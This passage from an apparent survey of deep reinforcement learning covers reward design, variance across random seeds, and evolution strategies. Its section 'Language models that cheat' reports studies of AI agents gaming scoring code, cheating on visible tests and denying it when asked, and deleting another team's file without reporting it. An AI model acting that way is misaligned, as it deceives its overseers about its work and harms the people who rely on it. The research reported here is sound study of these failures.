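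The Lego arm is harder to classify. The height of the block was only one term in the reward, and a finished stack might well have earned more than a tipped block. If so, the arm had also stopped at a local optimum, which the designers had created while trying to make the task easier.

### Clean rewards, human judges and better algorithms

Irpan noticed that deep RL tended to succeed on tasks that offered almost unlimited experience, often from self-play, and a reward that was easy to learn from and hard to game. The reward is especially clear in chess and Go, where a program either wins or it doesn't.

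He also singled out neural architecture search, in which an RL agent designs neural networks and its reward is each network's accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy is what the designers care about, and even an improvement from 70% to 71% gives the agent something to learn from. The agent produced state-of-the-art designs after about 12,800 tries, which is very few for deep RL, although each try required training a network.

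For tasks without such a convenient score, Clark and Amodei had suggested human feedback in their post on the boat race. Very little of it, they thought, might have stopped the circling. Amodei then worked with Paul Christiano and others on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which people watch two short clips of an agent and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the rewards it assigns. If $R(A)$ is the total reward the model assigns to clip *A*, it predicts that a person will prefer *A* to *B* with probability

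$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the model's rewards until its predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. If one clip's total reward is 1 higher than another's, for example, the model predicts that 73% of judges will choose it. Nobody has to define a good backflip or a well-stacked block, as long as people can recognise one.

Learning a reward from human feedback was a good answer to the dilemma between sparse and shaped rewards. Irpan was impressed that a reward learned this way was easier to learn from than the original hand-written one. But the agent could now exploit the reward by looking good to the judges without doing the task. In one of Christiano's tasks, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the people watching thought it had succeeded. More feedback can correct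 an error like this once somebody notices it.

Two years after Irpan's post, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel replied with *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*. Tessler wrote that researchers had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list, with more efficient algorithms, rewards learned from preferences, and methods better suited to escaping poor local optima. Tessler acknowledged that people set different thresholds for saying that deep RL "works", and counted it as working if agents consistently found good solutions, whereas a few years earlier some seeds would succeed and many would fail completely. Tessler's post deals mainly with continuous control, the area of the MuJoCo tasks.

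The reply is fair on local optima, though some of the evidence for it came from better tuning rather than new ideas. The TD3 algorithm had failed badly in earlier results on Humanoid, a MuJoCo task with a human-shaped body, but Tessler made it competitive with the best methods by adjusting its settings. The reply adds less on reward design. The work on preferences it relies on includes Christiano's paper, which Irpan had already recommended in 2018. An agent that consistently finds high-reward policies will also find those that exploit a badly designed reward, as when the boat in a racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

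Tessler described another way a reward can go wrong. Researchers usually judge an agent by its total reward over a fixed number of steps but train it to maximise a discounted sum, and the best policies for the two can differ. In Tessler's experiments with TD3, a discount factor of 0.99 suited Hopper, while Swimmer, another MuJoCo task, needed a longer horizon. In practice, the discount factor is therefore another part of the objective that researchers have to choose for each task.

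### Language models that cheat

Irpan's agents had no information about what their designers intended. The simulated cheetah received the positions and speeds of its joints and a numerical reward, none of which indicated that cheetahs run on their feet. Reward design has remained a problem even for language models, which learn a great deal about what people want from the text they are trained on.

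METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up. The models also showed that they knew users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. So their behaviour, unlike the cheetah's, is not explained by a lack of relevant knowledge.

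RL training is a likely cause of reward hacking. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built two models, V3 and R1-Zero, on the same pretrained network, and R1-Zero's further training consisted of RL. On identical multi-step tasks, such as processing data or making a program run faster, R1-Zero exploited flaws substantially more often. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison is strong evidence of a link but does not completely isolate the effect of RL. Rogero (2026) explained in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a cheat that succeeds during training earns reward, which makes further cheating more likely. Policy gradient methods are designed to reinforce rewarded behavior in this way.

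The habit of cheating may also spread to other behaviour. Anthropic research published in August 2026 found that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

Agents can cheat even when they are not shown a reward. In experiments with six leading models, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Passing tests is the kind of clean, checkable goal that Irpan had recommended, but it is clean only if the tests cover everything the user wants.

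Models now vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, Faisal reported, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%.

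The order near the top is uncertain because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan also counts some behavior that Irpan would not have called reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Like the robot that tipped over the Lego block, the agent met the stated goal but violated an unstated requirement.

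The rates differ widely even within one company. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently build models that cheat much less, although it is unclear from these figures whether better rewards, other training or greater ability made the difference.

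## Random seeds and irreproducible results

Chance alone can determine whether an agent ends up in a local optimum, like the cheetah on its back. Every training run involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the actions the agent tries while exploring. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so changing only the seed gives a different run of the same experiment. In 2017, researchers at McGill University and Microsoft's Maluuba laboratory ran popular deep RL algorithms with different seeds, and the results varied enough to cast doubt on many of the field's published comparisons.

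### Why early luck compounds

Supervised learning also depends on the seed, but less. Two image classifiers with different seeds start from different weights and see the images in a different order, but they learn from the same labeled images. An RL agent produces its own training data, so an agent that happens to find reward early goes on to collect more useful experience, while an unlucky one keeps collecting experience that teaches it little.

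Suppose random behaviour reaches the reward in one rollout out of 1,000, and an agent explores for 1,000 rollouts before it settles on a policy. The chance that it never reaches the reward is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so about 63% of runs have at least one success to learn from. The same code could produce some agents that master the task and others that learn nothing, and the average score would not be typical of either group.

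When Irpan started at Google Brain, he expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks, but several bugs stretched the work to six. His test task was Pendulum, in which the agent observes three numbers, chooses one torque and earns more reward the closer the pendulum gets to vertical. After fixing all the bugs, he trained ten agents that differed only in their random seeds. Seven learned the task and three failed, which he said counts as working in deep RL. If a supervised program had failed that often, he would have been sure it contained a bug. In deep RL, he couldn't tell whether a failure came from a bug, poor settings or bad luck, so the real bugs took a long time to find.

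The problem has outlasted the algorithms of that time. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, failed in 30% of its runs on a task of swinging a pendulum upright. By Tessler's standard, deep RL works if agents consistently find good solutions, and PPO did not meet that standard on this task.

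To compare algorithms, Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the range of possible scores. The gap never exceeded 5% in their supervised experiments. It averaged 29% for PPO on 21 of the tasks, and 12% for TD-MPC, an algorithm that plans with a learned model. PPO's gap was 33% in the last 100,000 steps of training, so runs that started slowly do not explain it.

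### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known demonstration. The researchers used TRPO, an older policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained it on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave *t* = −9.09 and *p* = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this *p* means that two groups of runs of the same algorithm would differ this much in fewer than one in 600 comparisons.

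The result had first appeared in a workshop paper by some of the same people, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017). A similar split on Hopper in that paper showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.18). Both tests average over the whole learning curve, so their *p*-values are hard to interpret exactly. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that results from five seeds can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

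Papers at the time normally used five or fewer seeds, and some reported only the best few of a larger set of runs. If 30% of runs fail and a researcher trains ten agents but reports the best five, the reported results will contain no failures 95% of the time. Islam and colleagues noted that several well-known codebases included a routine for finding the best seed.

The choice of code mattered as much as the seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO with the same network and settings, and got these average returns over five seeds, with standard errors:

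| TRPO implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The OpenAI version of TRPO did worst on HalfCheetah but best on Hopper, so it wasn't simply broken. Still, a new algorithm that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would have looked much better than one version of TRPO and worse than another.

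Network size had even larger effects. PPO averaged 2,201 on HalfCheetah with two hidden layers of 64 units each, but −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The same change raised the score of one implementation of DDPG, an algorithm that learns action values along with a policy, from 4,198 to 5,579. With the larger network, PPO changed its policy about 33 times as much per update, so it probably needed different settings. A researcher who gave every algorithm the same network to be fair could therefore have unintentionally determined which one scored highest.

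Even the scale of the rewards affected results. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number cannot change which policy is best, but DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. Earlier papers had recommended a factor of 0.1, whereas Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without rescaling.

The ranking of algorithms also depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, DDPG averaged about 5,000 and TRPO 1,250, but on Hopper, DDPG averaged 1,632 and TRPO 2,965. Reporting only one of these tasks could have made either algorithm look clearly better.

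### How many seeds are enough

A failure rate like the one on Irpan's Pendulum shows why five seeds are too few. If each run fails with probability 0.3, the chance of seeing no failures in five runs is

$$0.7^5\approx0.17$$

and the chance of seeing three or more is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k}\approx0.16$$

If researchers each ran the same code with five seeds, about one in six would conclude that the algorithm always works, and about one in six would conclude that it usually fails. Two researchers' failure counts would differ by at least two about 30% of the time.

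In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared an implementation of DDPG with itself on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each side, and found a significant difference (*p* = 0.031). They had first presented the two sides as two unnamed "famous" algorithms.

Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. In their next example, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. One adds noise to the agent's actions and the other adds noise to the network's weights. Over five seeds, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. They used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its estimated uncertainty:

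$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_2-\bar{x}_1}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/N}}=\frac{1382}{\sqrt{(1341^2+990^2)/5}}\approx1.85$$

The difference was too small to be significant (*p* = 0.1). A calculation showed that if the true difference was this large, a test with five seeds would miss it 51% of the time and a test with ten seeds 19% of the time. A test with ten seeds did find a significant difference.

No single number of seeds is right for every comparison. A standard approximation for the number each algorithm needs is

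$$N\approx16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. It gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the DDPG example it gives about 12 seeds. Halving the difference multiplies the number by four, so small improvements are very expensive to prove.

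The formula requires a good estimate of $\sigma$, and estimates from a handful of runs tend to be too low. Colas and colleagues therefore advised running at least 20 seeds in a pilot study, then using more seeds than the formula called for. They preferred Welch's test to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, because with five seeds the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They also recommended a stricter threshold than 5% and a correction for multiple comparisons. Few researchers had the computing power for all this, although a study of random search as an alternative to deep RL used 100 seeds.

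A trained agent's score can also vary from one game to the next. Clary, Foley and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games with ten seeds each and had every agent play 100 games (*Let's Play Again*, 2019). For one algorithm on Q\*bert, the scores fell into two clusters, and the average, 2,425, was among the least common scores. The researchers recommended publishing the whole distribution of scores, which takes little extra computation because playing more games requires no further training.

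### Unreliable progress and the question of a limit

These experiments show that much of the reported progress in deep RL was unreliable, but they don't show that the method had reached a limit. Irpan's seven successful Pendulum runs prove that the algorithm could learn the task. A user who can test agents safely can train three and keep the best. With a 30% failure rate, the chance that all three fail is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. In a simulator, unlike on a real robot, failed runs use little more than computing time.

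Tasks on which every seed fails are better evidence of a limit to deep reinforcement learning than tasks on which only some do. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, even the 95th percentile run of TD-MPC scored below 200 out of 1,000 on 17 of 48 tasks. A critic would still have to argue that no better algorithm or longer training could solve these tasks, and variation between seeds is not evidence for that.

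The findings weakened one of the optimists' arguments, that a steady stream of better algorithms was bringing general AI closer. If researchers could not tell which of two algorithms was better, they could not be sure that newer ones were improvements. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) attributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, which it had largely replaced, to "code-level optimizations", details that appear only in the program or that papers mention in passing. The improvement was real, but it did not come mainly from the idea that distinguished PPO from TRPO.

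*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2021 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and co-workers, offered statistics for researchers who can do only a few runs per task. It popularised the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so that one exceptional run has little influence on the result. It also popularised a confidence interval that pools runs from many tasks.

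The interquartile mean can hide failures when applied to a single task. If seven runs score 100 and three score zero, the ordinary mean is 70 and the interquartile mean is 90. Tanaka and Mahmood raised a related objection to confidence intervals, which show how precisely researchers know the average. With enough runs, the interval becomes very narrow even if 30% of agents fail. The average may be enough for choosing between algorithms, but anyone about to train a single agent needs to know how much results vary between runs.

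Some of the field's progress holds up when algorithms are tested with many seeds. Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN and Rainbow, a 2017 successor that combines several improvements, 100 times on each of five Atari games. Averaged over the games, Rainbow's 5th percentile run scored 49% on their scale, well above the 28% of DQN's 95th percentile run. Rainbow's scores still varied nearly as much between seeds as DQN's did.

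### Seeds and evaluation noise in language models

RL on language models adds another source of chance. A language model usually samples its answers at random, so its score can change each time the same test is run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each, and the scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on small tests such as AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running a model on different computer clusters could shift its score by up to 8 points.

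Published models were then retested under identical conditions, with results on the small tests averaged over ten evaluations. Most of the RL gains disappeared for models built on R1-Distill, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. The Open-RS models, for instance, had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but none was significantly better than R1-Distill. DeepScaleR was an exception, raising the AIME 2024 score from 28.7% to 37.0%.

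RL had clearer effects on models without this kind of training. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 64% to 79% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where scores varied by less than a point. So the retest discredited many specific claims about RL as a last stage of training, but not the claim that it can help.

Practitioners run into the same problem with their own tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on RL with one or a few GPUs, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test used 500.

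Running more evaluations cannot remove the variation between training runs, but this variation is often smaller than in the older experiments. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Over three seeds, online RL averaged 58.0% and supervised training 54.4%, with standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.59 points. The gap is about six times the standard deviation, so three seeds are enough to detect it.

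Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference. A model that already solves 30% of its training problems has a 94% chance of solving a typical problem at least once in eight attempts, so early luck matters far less than it does for an agent that finds a reward once in 1,000 rollouts.

An apparent lack of variation can also result from a bug. Li discovered that a standard software component had ignored the seed in the supervised runs, making runs identical when they should have differed. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the main comparisons and found that the results did vary, by up to 2 points in a larger model.

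Scores on small benchmarks can vary widely between runs even when the overall average is stable. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeated RL training three times for each of two models. The standard deviation of the average score was below 1 point for both, but on AIME it was 5.1 points for one of them. By the approximation above, proving a 2-point improvement on AIME would then take about 100 runs of each method. When the noise comes from evaluation, repeated testing can reduce it with less compute than repeated training. Evaluation noise was the main source of variation on individual benchmarks in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), whose near-identical RL runs differed by only about 2 points on average.

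Because training is expensive, researchers often use only one or three seeds. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used three runs to set its margin of error. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new RL method with GRPO, a standard one, on AIME problems. With the seed used for the main experiment, the new method raised the share of correct single answers from 7.6% to 8.6%. With the other two seeds it did slightly worse than GRPO, and across all three its lead was about 0.1 points. Its lead was more consistent when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. The share of problems solved at least once then rose by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

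In other cases the seed changes the conclusion. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning after RL with two different rewards, using three seeds for each. With a reward for accuracy, the three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher who had trained only one model could have reported a significant effect in either direction.

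## Random search and evolution strategies as rivals

Even if researchers could not tell which of two deep RL algorithms was better, they could check whether either beat a much simpler method. In 2017 and 2018, several groups tried methods that use neither policy gradients nor learned values, and found them competitive on the standard tasks. The simplest adds random noise to a policy's weights, measures whether the score rises or falls, and moves the weights accordingly.

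### Varying the actions or the weights

A policy gradient method explores by varying the agent's actions at each step, while random search changes the policy's weights once before each rollout. The agent then follows the altered policy until the rollout ends.

HalfCheetah illustrates why varying a policy's weights might have an advantage over varying its actions. The agent receives 17 measurements and controls six joints, so over 1,000 steps an agent that adds noise to its actions makes 6,000 random choices and must work out from the rewards which of them helped. A linear policy, which computes the force at each joint as a weighted sum of the measurements, has only 6 × 17 = 102 weights, so random search makes 102 random choices per rollout, however long the rollout lasts. With a network of a million weights, varying the actions would involve fewer random choices.

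Random search also ignores a lot of information. It uses only the total reward for an episode, while a policy gradient method can use the reward at each step and the action that preceded it. By LeCun's measure, random search learns from even fewer bits than the algorithms he criticized.

### One step by hand

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, describe a basic version that is at least 50 years old and that several fields have rediscovered. It draws *N* random directions $\delta_k$, each with one normally distributed number per weight. For each direction it runs two rollouts, one with a small multiple of the direction added to the weights $\theta$ and one with the same amount subtracted. The update is

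$$\theta_{j+1}=\theta_j+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[r(\theta_j+\nu\delta_k)-r(\theta_j-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

where *r* is the return, $\nu$ sets the size of the perturbations and $\alpha$ the size of the step.

Take an invented policy that balances a pole using two weights, one for the pole's angle and one for its speed. Both weights start at zero, with $\nu=0.1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and two directions:

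| Direction | Weights tried | Returns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −0.4) | (0.12, −0.04) and (−0.12, 0.04) | 30 and 20 | +10 |
| (−0.5, 0.8) | (−0.05, 0.08) and (0.05, −0.08) | 26 and 22 | +4 |

The step is then

$$\frac{0.01}{2}\left[10\,(1.2,\,-0.4)+4\,(-0.5,\,0.8)\right]=(0.05,\,-0.004)$$

The weight for the angle rises to 0.05. The weight for the speed hardly changes, because the contributions from the two directions nearly cancel. The method never computes a gradient, but on average its steps follow the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the return.

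Mania and colleagues made three additions and called the result Augmented Random Search (ARS).

Scaling divides each step by the standard deviation of the returns used to compute it, about 3.8 in the example. On Humanoid, a small change to a good walking policy can make the body fall at once, so returns vary increasingly as training goes on. Without scaling, the steps at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start. Scaling also cancels the effect of multiplying all the rewards by a constant, whereas DDPG had failed on HalfCheetah when Henderson and colleagues shrank the rewards.

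Normalising an input means subtracting its average so far and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the same change in weight changes the output far more for a measurement that ranges from 90 to 100 than for one that ranges from −1 to 1. ARS could not learn Humanoid without normalisation.

To drop the worst directions, ARS ranks them by the better of their two returns and uses only the top few. In the example, it would keep the first row of the table, whose better return was 30, and ignore the other. Mania and colleagues had no theory for why this should help, but on Walker2d it cut the episodes needed from 89,600 to 24,000.

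### From 1,440 CPUs to a linear policy

Random search became a serious rival to deep RL in 2017, when Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI published a version called evolution strategies (ES). They used neural network policies, replaced the returns with their ranks, and passed the result to a standard optimiser. ES often needed more experience than policy gradients. On Hopper, for example, it took 31.6 million time steps to reach a return that TRPO reached in 4.6 million. But ES is easy to run in parallel on many machines. On 1,440 CPUs, it reached a return of 6,000 on Humanoid in about 10 minutes, while TRPO took about a day.

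Two other papers from 2017 simplified different parts of deep RL. Rajeswaran and colleagues used a form of policy gradient to train linear policies instead of neural networks, and these policies were competitive on the MuJoCo tasks. Such and colleagues trained neural networks with a genetic algorithm on problems that included Atari games. The algorithm selects the highest-scoring networks, makes randomly mutated copies of them and repeats the process, without averaging the results into a single update. It gave encouraging results with networks of up to about four million weights.

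Mania and colleagues then combined random search with linear policies. They measured how many episodes ARS needed to reach a set return, averaged over three seeds, and compared this with the figures that Rajeswaran and colleagues had reported for two other methods:

| Task | ARS (linear) | Natural policy gradient (linear) | TRPO (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
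| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |

On Humanoid, ARS found linear policies with average returns above 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. On a single machine with 48 CPUs, half of 100 runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes. Mania and colleagues estimated that ES needed at least 15 times as much computation as ARS.

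Because ARS needed little computation, the researchers could test it on 100 new seeds per task, and the results were less impressive. ARS succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. The earlier three-seed result for Walker2d therefore seems to overstate how reliable ARS was. At a 20% success rate, three seeds would all succeed less than 1% of the time, but the researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings using those same three seeds. Some of the ARS humanoids also hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

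The researchers had also changed the reward. Humanoid gives 5 points for every step the body stays up, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. ARS kept finding policies that stood still, so the researchers removed this bonus during training but kept it when measuring final scores. Because the rival methods' scores came from earlier papers, part of ARS's lead may have come from a better training reward.

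### Weak algorithms or easy tests

One interpretation of these results is that deep RL algorithms added little. Policy gradients and random search both learn from rollouts, but policy gradients use far more of the detail in each one. If random search does just as well without that detail, then using it gives policy gradients little benefit.

The comparison with TRPO supports this, but newer algorithms did better than ARS in some tests. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a deep RL algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, it scored about 11,500, compared with 5,024 for ARS. SAC also led on Ant, while ARS led on Hopper and Walker2d. After a million steps on Walker2d, PPO scored about 3,500 and ARS 894.

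The other interpretation is that the tasks were too easy to show what deep RL could do. A MuJoCo agent receives the positions and speeds of its joints directly, so it does not have to recognise anything. If 102 weights are enough for HalfCheetah, the task is a poor test of what a neural network adds. The scoring made the problem worse, because some earlier papers had treated a return of 2,500 on Humanoid as success, and a robot can get that by standing still.

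Defenders of deep RL can point to tasks where linear policies fail. In Pac-Man, the player should run from a ghost, except after eating a power pill, when it should chase the ghost. Suppose a policy receives the ghost's position and whether the pill is active as two separate inputs. A linear policy gives each input a fixed weight, so the pill changes the output by the same amount wherever the ghost is, and can't reverse the response to the ghost. A neural network can reverse it by combining the two inputs. Playing from pixels constantly requires such combinations.

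This is a good argument for neural networks but not for policy gradients or Q-learning, since ES and genetic algorithms had also trained networks to play Atari games. The success of random search doesn't count against the from-scratch claim either, because random search also learns by trial and error from reward, and these policies started with no knowledge of their task.

Benjamin Recht, one of the three researchers behind ARS, did not conclude that the field should pursue random search. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018), a survey for RL researchers and control engineers, compared methods on the linear quadratic regulator. In this classic control problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. A simple model-based method applies random controls, fits the unknown coefficients to the observed movements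 by least squares, and calculates the best controller for the fitted model.

Recht found that model-free methods were considerably less effective than model-based methods on the linear problem, in theory and in practice, and also on some harder, nonlinear problems. ARS, which is model-free, found nearly optimal controllers for a difficult version of the linear problem but needed more experience than model-based methods. Recht's objection was therefore close to LeCun's complaint that model-free agents need too many trials. Recht hoped to combine the strengths of model-free and model-based methods.

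The linear quadratic regulator favours model-based methods because the researcher already knows what form the model should take. Recht acknowledged the usual reply that finding a policy for one task is often easier than modelling the whole system.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Random search seemed least likely to work on language models. Earlier experiments with evolution strategies had typically tested 10,000 or more perturbed copies per update, on networks with at most a few million weights. In 2019, Vemula and colleagues had calculated that the difficulty of exploring in weights grows with the square of the number of weights, while the difficulty of exploring in actions grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the task's length.

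Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to train every weight in models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 randomly perturbed copies per update. Each copy answers the training questions without random sampling, so differences in score come only from the changed weights. The program converts the 30 scores to z-scores (how many standard deviations each lies from their mean), multiplies each copy's noise by its z-score, and adds a fraction of the average to the model's weights. It stores only the random seed for each copy and regenerates the noise when needed, so training takes little more memory than running the model.

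The main test was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number using a given set of numbers. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues gave every method the same number of training evaluations, tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model, and used one group of settings for ES throughout. The percentages of problems solved included:

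| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two versions) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES also seemed less prone to reward hacking. When the reward depended only on how short an answer was, some GRPO runs produced short strings of nonsense symbols, but none of the ES runs did. Qiu and colleagues suggested that ES avoids this because it maximises the average score of many slightly different models, and a hack that works for one exact set of weights usually fails when the weights change slightly. They tested only one model and did not isolate the cause.

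*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce the large lead over GRPO. It used the same ES code with a different GRPO implementation, on two models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 percentage points. On Countdown with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, ES scored 15.2%, close to the original 16.8%, but GRPO scored 37.6%, compared with 14.5% in the original study. This suggests that much of the original gap came from a weak GRPO baseline, although the two studies may also have measured accuracy differently. In a 2026 conference poster that added mathematics benchmarks, Qiu and colleagues described ES as "competitive" with strong RL methods.

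Abdi and colleagues also found that ES reduced a model's existing abilities. As Countdown training continued, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its peak, while the GRPO model's accuracy stayed stable. They attributed the drop to how far ES had moved the weights, which was about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disputed this explanation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. In their experiments, ES moved the weights about 40 times as far as GRPO did, yet performance on other tasks mostly held up. They thought Abdi's model had overfitted a small training set. Their evidence is broader, covering four models and several held-out tasks, but they accepted that ES may preserve abilities unevenly. GRPO produced larger average gains when a model had one attempt at each problem, while ES did better with 16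 or 32 attempts.

### Why so crude a search works

A random direction in a space of *d* weights has a typical length of about $\sqrt{d}$, of which only about 1 lies along the direction that improves the score fastest. Averaging *N* perturbed copies preserves the useful part and shrinks the rest by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the ratio of useless to useful movement is about

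$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{7\times10^{9}}{30}}\approx 15{,}000$$

*Hyper-ES* (2026) treats this as a reason to expect direct ES to be ineffective and unstable in language models, and restricts the search to a few directions likely to matter. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) does the same arithmetic but concludes that, since ES does improve these models, they must tolerate enormous random changes to their weights as long as the changes are in directions that barely affect performance.

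Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, proposed that a small number of directions determine most of the improvement, and that this number does not grow in proportion to model size. On this account, many different perturbations help because they overlap with the same few directions. They inferred this from how training behaved and did not measure the directions. With fixed settings, the training score often rose to a peak and then fell, which they attributed to accumulated drift in directions that do not help.

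Dailey and colleagues found that evolution strategies can improve a model even when every perturbed copy is worse than the original. Partway through training on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 copies scored lower than the unperturbed model, but the model kept improving. The perturbations are nearly equal in length, so they all lower the model's score by a similar amount, and converting the scores to z-scores removes this shared drop. The remaining differences indicate which directions are better, and the averaged step is short enough to avoid most of the drop. Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the original but slowed learning, because measurement noise obscured the differences between copies.

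This effect does not require pretraining, since Dailey and colleagues also observed it in an image classifier whose 60,000 weights started at random values. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) shows the effect of pretraining more clearly, with an even cruder search. Gan and Isola made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, changed each copy's weights at random, kept the 50 copies that scored best, and let them vote on each answer. With the same training computation, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES, although voting improved those methods too.

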